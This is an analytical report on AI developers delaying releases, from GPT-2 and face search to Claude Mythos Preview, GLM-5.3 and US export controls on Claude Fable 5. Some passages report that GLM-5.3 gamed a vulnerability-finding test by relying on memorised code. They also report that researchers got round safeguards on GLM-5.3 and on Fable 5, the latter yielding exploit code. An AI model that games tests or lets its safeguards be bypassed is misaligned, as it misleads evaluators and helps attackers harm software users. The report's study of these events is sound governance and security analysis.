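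OpenAI found no strong evidence that people misused GPT-2, even after half-sized and then full-sized models had been public for months. This lack of visible harm counts against the company's original worry. It also underlies a common objection to the delayed release, which is that if GPT-2 was never dangerous, delaying it protected nobody, and we can learn nothing from the episode about how to handle a model that is dangerous.

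But OpenAI was also testing the practice of delaying a release. It said so in its first announcement, and in November it explained that it had kept to its schedule even after larger models appeared, to give other developers a complete "test case". The employee who called the decision partly symbolic told Shevlane that publication habits had to change while the matter still seemed like a joke, because starting in five years would be too late. A harmless model was a good choice for this test, which did not require a real danger. The trial showed that companies would hold back for a rival they disagreed with, that students with free computing might not, and that an informal conversation could persuade at least one person to cooperate.

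The trial also had drawbacks. Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to advertise its work, which could make them less likely to believe a later warning. Grover's lead author thought withholding the larger models was the greatest danger, because defenders could not study them before attackers built their own. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so the trial did not test whether a company would wait when waiting meant losing customers. Anthropic did face that loss when it held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

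In 2020, OpenAI ran its next model, GPT-3, on computers it controlled and let approved customers send requests to it, instead of publishing the parameters in stages as it had with GPT-2. GPT-3 also cost at least ten times as much to train as GPT-2, which left far fewer people able to copy it.

### Face search at Google and Facebook

A face-search tool takes a photograph of a stranger and finds other pictures of the same person, often with a name attached. Google had built one by 2011 and planned to include it in Google Goggles, an app that identified things in photos. Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, told a conference on 31 May 2011, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* records him adding that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then withheld.

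Schmidt gave several reasons over about a year. In 2010 Google had just angered users by exposing their contacts through Buzz, its social network, and critics warned that strangers could use face recognition for stalking and fraud. Google then said it would test the technology more thoroughly before any launch, according to ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*. In May 2011 Schmidt called the accuracy of face recognition "very concerning" and feared that making it popular would lead governments to pass sweeping laws, according to a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in *Schmidt* (2011). Later that month he said people could use it in a "very bad way". Together, these reasons suggest that Google was protecting its reputation and its freedom from regulation as well as the public.

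Facebook had a working demonstration of face recognition by early 2017. *The technology Facebook and Google didn't dare release*, a *New York Times* article, describes an engineer in a conference room with a smartphone strapped to the brim of his baseball cap. When he looked at a colleague, the phone called out the colleague's name. In 2021 the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that a tool for identifying someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and needed a public debate, according to IAPP's *Facebook, Google may have unreleased biometrics capabilities* (2023).

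There is good evidence that these tools existed. Schmidt described Google's in public, and Kashmir Hill, the *Times* reporter who investigated Facebook's, watched a video of the demonstration. There is less evidence of how well they worked, and naming a few colleagues in a room is much easier than finding one face among billions.

### How Clearview AI came to sell it

Clearview AI, a small New York company, offered the face search that the two giants would not. Hill traced its history in a 2023 radio interview, Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*. The founders first used an early version of the tool, called Smart Checker, in January 2017 to keep left-wing protesters out of a party for Donald Trump's supporters. The investor Peter Thiel provided the company's first funding. Clearview copied photos in bulk from Facebook, Instagram,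 LinkedIn, Venmo and millions of other websites without asking, and built its matching software when researchers were sharing face-recognition algorithms openly online.

Clearview offered the app to grocery stores, hotels and property companies, and let potential investors try it. One grocery-store owner used it to identify a man his daughter was out with. Clearview's main customers were the police. By autumn 2019, when Hill first heard of the company, it was telling police forces that hundreds of agencies used the app, but almost nobody outside law enforcement knew it existed. The company's collection of faces grew from three billion in January 2020 to 30 billion in 2023, Hill told the EFF, a digital rights group.

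In Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023), Hill concluded that Clearview had made "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one", though experts she consulted in 2019 had assumed a technical advance. Google and Facebook had the skill to build such a product and far more money, but both thought it unethical and possibly illegal and did not want to be first. They also failed to protect the photos from being copied. After Hill's first article, several companies wrote to Clearview demanding that it stop copying pictures from their sites. By 2023 none had sued, and as far as Hill knew, Clearview had deleted nothing.

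The lead time depends on what counts as an equivalent. Google's lead was 68 months, measured from Schmidt's statement in May 2011 to the first known use of Smart Checker. Facebook had no lead by that measure, because its demonstration took place at about the same time as that first use. But Smart Checker was an early version. Clearview had collected a billion photos only by the end of 2018, according to getAbstract, a book-summary service. Measured to that date, Google's lead was about 90 months and Facebook's was nearly two years.

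Both companies chose to hold back face search, and fear of the law strengthened that choice. Illinois, for example, already restricted how companies could use people's faces. Competition had not changed their choice by October 2023, when Allyn (2023), in *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*, reported that most industry observers thought it eventually would. Clearview gave them little reason to hurry, because it sold to the police and took no users from Facebook or searches from Google. If they had been withholding face search to protect an existing product, a rival should have prompted them to release it, so legal and reputational risk is a better explanation.

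Their restraint still mattered after Clearview appeared. Under public pressure, Clearview limited its product to police and security work. Ordinary people could use PimEyes, a face-search website that two programmers in Poland created, but it did not search social media and found fewer photos. Facebook's users had spent years attaching names to their faces, so a tool from Facebook would probably have been much more powerful than anything the public could get in 2023.

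### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot nearly three years before ChatGPT. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on social media conversations. Shevlane notes that they released neither the model nor a demonstration, citing challenges with safety and bias. Google showed a successor, LaMDA, at its developer conference in May 2021. In August 2022 it began letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app limited to a few narrow tasks, such as a conversation about dogs.

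OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. It opened a waiting list to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, nearly sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's release, and dropped the waiting list in May.

Google's leaders said the company had been cautious earlier to protect its reputation and because of concerns about accuracy. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told a staff meeting in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose, CNBC reported. Chatbots could invent facts, and people relied on Google for correct ones. Cost was another obstacle. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably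 cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google launched Bard on a smaller version of LaMDA that needed less computing power.

Google also had to protect search advertising, which brought in about $162 billion in 2022, more than half of Alphabet's revenue. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, so a successful one might have reduced some of Google's most profitable sales while costing more to run than search.

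In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the US government's competition case against Google that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, where it handled about 90% of American queries. He cited a 2020 study in which Google found that it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. These findings show that Google could delay a chatbot with little risk to its business. They do not establish that it did so to protect search, because the case was about Google's payments to be the default search engine on phones and browsers.

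Without competition from ChatGPT, Google would almost certainly have waited longer to release Bard. Google had not solved the accuracy problem. Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day investors noticed. Once ChatGPT was out, Bard's opening probably had to wait until Google turned a research model into a product that could serve large numbers of people, though Google's caution may have added some time.

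Google's quick response to ChatGPT fits the replacement effect, but concern for reputation could also explain it, because people were less likely to blame Google for a chatbot that made mistakes once millions were already using one. The timing of the response therefore doesn't show which motive mattered more.

Google did not rush to follow earlier rivals. Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022, and the next month Character.AI, a start-up founded by two former Google engineers who had worked on LaMDA, opened its own to the public. Google hurried only when a chatbot became popular enough to look like a new way of finding information. Even then, it was acting on a threat it expected. When the search case went to trial in late 2023, no witness described chatbots as a near-term danger to search engines, and Mehta did not treat them as serious potential competitors until his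 2025 ruling on remedies.

Google's lead was about 18 months from LaMDA's announcement to ChatGPT, or 16 if Character.AI counts as the first equivalent. Counting from Meena, it was 34 months. These figures are rough because Google let too few outsiders test its models for anyone to compare them properly with later ones. Waiting can also shorten a company's lead, because employees who want their work released can leave and build it again elsewhere, as the engineers behind Character.AI did.

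### The Claude that Anthropic did not release

Anthropic, then about a year old, made a similar choice for a different reason. It said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company did not want to speed up AI progress by demonstrating what the most capable models could do. It offered Claude to businesses on 14 March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and those already public had narrowed.

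ChatGPT ended Anthropic's lead after roughly six to nine months, and Claude reached customers three and a half months later. Anthropic's reluctance delayed the release, if its account is accurate, and competition from rivals ended that reluctance. The replacement effect cannot explain the delay, because Anthropic had no older product to protect. The young company may also have lacked the staff and computing power to serve many customers, but outsiders cannot tell how much that mattered.

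Anthropic says it held Claude back to avoid starting a race, which is the reverse of preemption. The decision delayed Claude by about a year, but it could delay public chatbots only until OpenAI, which did not share Anthropic's reluctance, was ready to release one.

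## Claude Mythos Preview: a model its maker held back

Nearly four years after Anthropic kept its first Claude for research, it also held back Claude Mythos Preview. By then it had customers who would have paid for the model and rivals who could sell them something else, so waiting cost it money. Unlike the earlier cases, this one has figures for how many software flaws the chosen users found while the public waited and how many they fixed.

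### From February to June 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company first had models of this class in February 2026, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). Staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

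At that point Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quoted its plan to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model and eventually offer Mythos-class models widely. In an update on 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had not released such a model because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It said much the same on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, to any customer who signed up.

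A week is a short time to solve a problem that no developer had solved. Amodei says stronger safeguards were in place by June. The work may have been nearly done when Anthropic published the earlier post, and the company may also have settled for less than the "highly robust" protection it had described. Some later evidence supports the safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways of getting round safeguards, and none worked on the Claude models that had them. But the researchers work for Anthropic, and a determined attacker would not stop at simple techniques.

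No government had forbidden the release, and Anthropic expected other companies to need another six to twelve months to catch up, so it had no obvious reason to hurry. Anthropic held the model back until June because of its own standard for safeguards, so the delay was mostly its own decision, even though nobody yet knew how to build the safeguards it wanted.

The delay was shorter than the four months reported in some headlines. Staff first used the model fifteen weeks before the release of Fable 5, and the first six weeks included testing that any careful developer would have done. The maker was clearly holding the model back only in the nine weeks after 7 April, when outsiders were already using it.

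### Who got access, and at what price

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others are the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the network equipment maker Cisco; Apple; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Google, a rival AI developer, was therefore using Anthropic's best model before Anthropic's own customers could. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

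The price was $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output, where tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in credits, enough for 800 billion tokens if they spent it all on output. It also promised $4 million in donations to groups that work on the security of open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such software, and volunteers often maintain it.

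On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access, in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose them by how much damage an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. About 200 organisations then had access, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need tools of this kind.

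Within weeks of the launch, there were reports that a group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*.

### What defenders found, and what they fixed

In the first month or so, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But Anthropic gave no total for how many flaws the partners had fixed.

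It gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Open-source flaws of high or critical severity, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them, and about 1% of the possible serious flaws the model flagged. The rows are not exact subsets of one another, because some maintainers asked for reports that nobody had checked yet. For flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 97 patches for 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects, or 6%.

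In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it odd that so few flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. Anthropic had offered three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, the usual wait before a finder makes a flaw public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

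The first of these reasons should have mattered less as the summer went on. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger when the project was nearly five months old. Anthropic had 26,153 findings by then. The ledger covered 2,736 of them and listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches. Even if the higher number is right and all those patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about three quarters of the flaws reported by that date would still have had no known patch when their 90 days were up or nearly up. Overload is therefore the better explanation, though quiet fixes could account for part of the gap.

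Garrity also found that the model overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. The ledger had more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are real. However, withdrawals make up only 9% of the ledger, close to the 8.6% error rate that Anthropic's figure implies. Most of the remaining entries are still waiting for a fix, so the true error rate could be higher.

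How quickly a flaw gets fixed seems to depend on who owns the code. In three weeks, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software. Volunteers had patched fewer than 100 of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found. Keeping Mythos Preview exclusive for longer would have added to the volunteers' backlog, and would have helped them only if they also got more people to work through it.

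Anthropic said it was waiting for safeguards, and the timing of Fable 5's release fits that statement. Most of the open-source flaws Anthropic knew about were still unpatched on 9 June, and it had not yet told the maintainers about many of them. It would not have released Fable 5 when it did if it had been waiting for repairs.

### Why Anthropic waited

Anthropic said it limited the model's release because of the danger of cyberattacks, particularly the model's skill at writing exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes this skill as one of the company's main motives for the limited rollout. In one of Anthropic's tests, on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to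 complete both simulated attacks from start to finish.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also concludes that the model was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of that analysis, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

Schneier says it is simply untrue that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) offers some support, noting that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models and that the security firm Aisle claimed to beat Mythos in several tests. But the case for caution rests mainly on the model's ability to write working exploits, which is a different task from finding flaws. Epoch AI points out that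 many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were too easy to separate them, and that the gap appears in newer, harder tests.

Anthropic supported the development of two of those newer tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which is a reason to give more weight to AISI's results. In one of AISI's simulations, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. Willison independently checked one discovery, a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and confirmed that the project had published a fix on 25 March and that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

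Another explanation is that Anthropic could not afford to serve the model to everyone. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* quotes a Reddit commenter who suspected that the model was "extremely expensive" to run. The high price is consistent with this explanation. The $100 million in credits is only weak evidence against it, because that is about 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and serving the public would have cost far more.

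A shortage of computing power may have reduced what Anthropic lost by waiting, but it does not explain the terms of access well. A company that is short of chips can raise its price or limit how much each customer uses. Anthropic instead chose partners by the importance of their software, gave them credits, and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. A shortage would not explain the limit to cybersecurity, because a token takes the same computing power to produce whatever the customer does with it.

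The third suspicion is that Anthropic wanted publicity. Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and people on Reddit recalled GPT-2. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement, but thought the caution was justified this time. A wish for publicity would explain why Anthropic announced the model so loudly. It explains the nine weeks without public sales less well, since Anthropic could have had the attention in April and started selling the model that same month.

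The attention probably made up for some of what Anthropic lost by waiting. In October 2026, Amodei replied to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, with a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. On Mythos he wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

He was defending his company's record, but the dates support his claim, at least for cybersecurity. On 23 June Axios reported that OpenAI's specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber had beaten Mythos 5, a later model in Anthropic's line, on key benchmarks. If that was the end of the lead, it had lasted seventeen weeks from the first staff use, and for fifteen of them the public could not buy a model of this class from Anthropic. Counted from the announcement, the lead lasted eleven weeks, and the company gave up nine of them. Rivals may have taken longer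 to catch up in the many other uses for which customers buy AI models, however, and Anthropic's own staff had the model throughout.

### GLM-5.3, and a shorter delay in China

OpenAI also restricts access to its most capable cyber models, so GPT-5.5-Cyber did not make this capability available to everyone. An open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, announced it on 14 August. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime.

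The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen noticed that Z.ai's wording echoed Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told them he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of model weights. So Anthropic's practice seems to have spread to a competitor in another country, though in a much shorter form.

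Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of its deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The delay had lasted eleven days, but by Anthropic's figures a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, so a partner who found one on the first day would typically still have been working on the fix. Z.ai could use the time to improve its safeguards, but NIST (2026), the US standards agency, had pointed out in July that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass such safeguards. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3.

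How close GLM-5.3 comes to Mythos Preview depends on the test. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model can find known flaws. That beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Mythos Preview had come near the top score in the spring, so the test no longer separates the strongest models well. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, as noze points out, Z.ai adjusted the time limit to each model's speed instead of using clock time, which makes its results hard to compare with anyone else's.

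The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models for the US government, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". They got round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the technique. The news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits.

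The security firm Irregular was slightly less impressed after testing GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks, each with many dependent steps. The model refused none and completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but still behind the leading closed ones. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

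In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot a change without understanding it. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so tests of this type may overstate the abilities of both open and closed models.

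Together, the results support treating GLM-5.3 as nearly equal to Mythos Preview at writing exploits and somewhat weaker at carrying out a long attack. GLM-5.2 would be the wrong end point. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but Opus 4.6 almost never wrote a working exploit by itself.

### How much time the wait bought

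The lead can start on any of three dates and end on either of two.

| Counting from | To the report on GPT-5.5-Cyber, 23 June | To the GLM-5.3 weights, 25 August |
|---|---|---|
| First staff use, 24 February | 17 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Announcement, 7 April | 11 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Release of Fable 5, 9 June | 2 weeks | 11 weeks |

Anthropic's lead over open weights was 26 weeks, at the lower end of Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity. The 20 weeks matter more for public safety, because if Anthropic had sold the model without strong safeguards on 7 April, attackers could have used it that long before they could download GLM-5.3. Withholding the model, which got most of the attention, accounts for nine of those weeks. The other eleven depended on Fable 5's safeguards or, for part of that time, on a US government order that kept it off the market.

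Twenty weeks probably overestimates the wait for some attackers. Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview in April, and a capable intelligence service may have had other tools. Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals had much to gain even from the earlier GLM-5.2, because they could run it privately and use it to manage teams of hacking agents. But attackers who needed the full ability of Mythos Preview for long attacks were still waiting after August.

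Landolt and colleagues estimated that a defender with Claude Mythos Preview needs about ten weeks to find a flaw and ship a patch, and that users take another nine weeks to install it, for a total of nineteen. A partner that started on 7 April could just about have protected its users before GLM-5.3 appeared. The 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had only twelve weeks, enough to ship a patch but not for most users to install it. Most of the open-source flaws were still unpatched, and Anthropic had not told the maintainers about many of them.

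Anthropic had also overestimated how much time defenders had. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. A Chinese company released the first open-weight one twelve weeks later. The forecast may still prove right, because it was about many companies rather than the first, but defenders who planned around December would have prepared too late.

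Even after the lead ended, not everyone could carry out attacks. According to 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued after the April announcement that downloading a model's weights is not enough to reproduce what it can do, because the user also needs computing power and good tools. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even at one byte each, they fill 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. This stops casual wrongdoers, but a criminal group with money can rent the machines.

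Attackers were also already using AI without a Mythos-class model. In the week that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and before anyone could download it, researchers at the firm Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Defenders use open weights as well. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because safeguards had made American frontier models refuse to help. Safeguards accounted for much of the 20 weeks, but they also hindered defenders.

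### Should safety depend on one company's restraint?

Anthropic alone decided in April to hold the model back. A Just Security article later that month argues that the public was lucky rather than protected. No regulator could have required Anthropic to do this, and the next company's leaders might see the same test results and decide to sell the model immediately or publish its weights.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks but does not say by how much, and its enforcement powers over models like Mythos Preview began only in August 2026. California and New York require developers to disclose information about their models but give no official the power to stop a release. An article in Just Security proposes giving a regulator that power. Companies could train and test models freely, but the regulator would examine a model before broad release and could block it if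 it crossed a threshold set in advance. One possible threshold, already in California's law, is a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths or of more than $1 billion in damage. Governments could enforce the rule through the few companies that supply advanced chips and cloud computing.

Events since April have both weakened and strengthened this argument. The US government had more power than the article supposed, since in June it forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. But in less than five months a company had published the weights of such a model, as feared.

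That company was Chinese, which is the best reason to doubt that a new American power would achieve much. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". On this view, governments should assume that everyone will soon have a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should shift effort from guardrails and export bans to securing government and private systems.

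No delay will last, as the reply says, but even a short one can be worth having because securing systems takes time. Just Security accepts that controls on chips only gain time. A power to block releases would matter most against an American company that was unwilling to wait. If one had released an equivalent of Mythos Preview without safeguards in April, Anthropic's partners would have had no head start. The same power would have had no effect on Z.ai, so in this case it could have secured at most the 20 weeks that Anthropic and its safeguards provided anyway.

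A country gains more from such an interval if people can repair more flaws before it ends. Anthropic promised $100 million in credits for a model that finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Governments could pay for more maintainers now, without any new power over AI companies.

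## When the US government set the date: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government interrupted two releases. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days, and it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at first. Each model was available to the public within three weeks. Congress had written no law for either situation, so officials relied on an export rule designed for other purposes and on the companies' willingness to cooperate.

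### The executive order of 2 June

A week before Fable 5 went on sale, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary scheme for companies that build "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models fall into that category. A company that joins the scheme can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and choose those partners together with officials.

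The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long a model may then stay with those partners, and the public's entire wait for GPT-5.6 came after the partners had it.

Trump nearly signed a stricter version of the order, but he called off a signing event on 21 May because he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead over China and everyone else, PBS reported. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former chief adviser on AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

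The signed order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new ones. This gives companies only limited protection, because another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the scheme "voluntary in form" but describes the classified tests and government-managed review period as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

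### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to any customer who signed up. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the programme that had given defenders Mythos Preview in April.

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the safeguards with the White House.

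At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either version, anywhere in the world. This applied even to its own foreign employees in the United States. The company shut off both versions for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

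Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both versions, and on 1 July customers around the world regained access to Fable 5.

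The government's permission was the binding limit for those nineteen days. Anthropic had a finished model and the chips to run it, and it wanted to sell the model. Access returned the day after the controls ended. Anthropic built a new safeguard in the meantime, but that work does not count as a separate technical delay because it was done to satisfy the government.

### An export rule applied to a chatbot

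American export law can apply even when technology stays in the country. If a company in California reveals controlled technology to a Canadian employee there, the law can treat this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department usually publishes lists of what it controls, but it can also privately notify a single company that a particular transaction now needs a licence, using what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before publishing a broader rule.

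Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick cited. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation, allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied that regulation to all foreigners, including Britons and Canadians. The law firm knew of no precedent for this.

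A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as exporting it. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text over the internet and gets text back, but never receives the model's weights. Commerce said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have it.

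Commerce's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories could use access for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A laboratory that asks enough questions can copy part of a model's ability, so access could amount to a slow transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises this defence and gives a good reason to doubt it. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of distillation should likewise not make a chatbot's answers a controlled technology.

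The legal case therefore looks weak, especially for foreigners living in the United States. Lutnick withdrew the directive a week after Legion LegalTech sued, so a court probably has little reason left to settle the question.

The rule shut out Americans because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. More notice might not have solved the problem, because many people reach Claude through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the routes that a login check would miss: internal tools, sales platforms, coding environments and automated agents that send requests to the model by themselves. An American firm with one foreign employee could break the rule without anyone there opening Claude. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have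 worked, because the rule also covered foreigners in the United States.

### What officials feared, and Anthropic's answer

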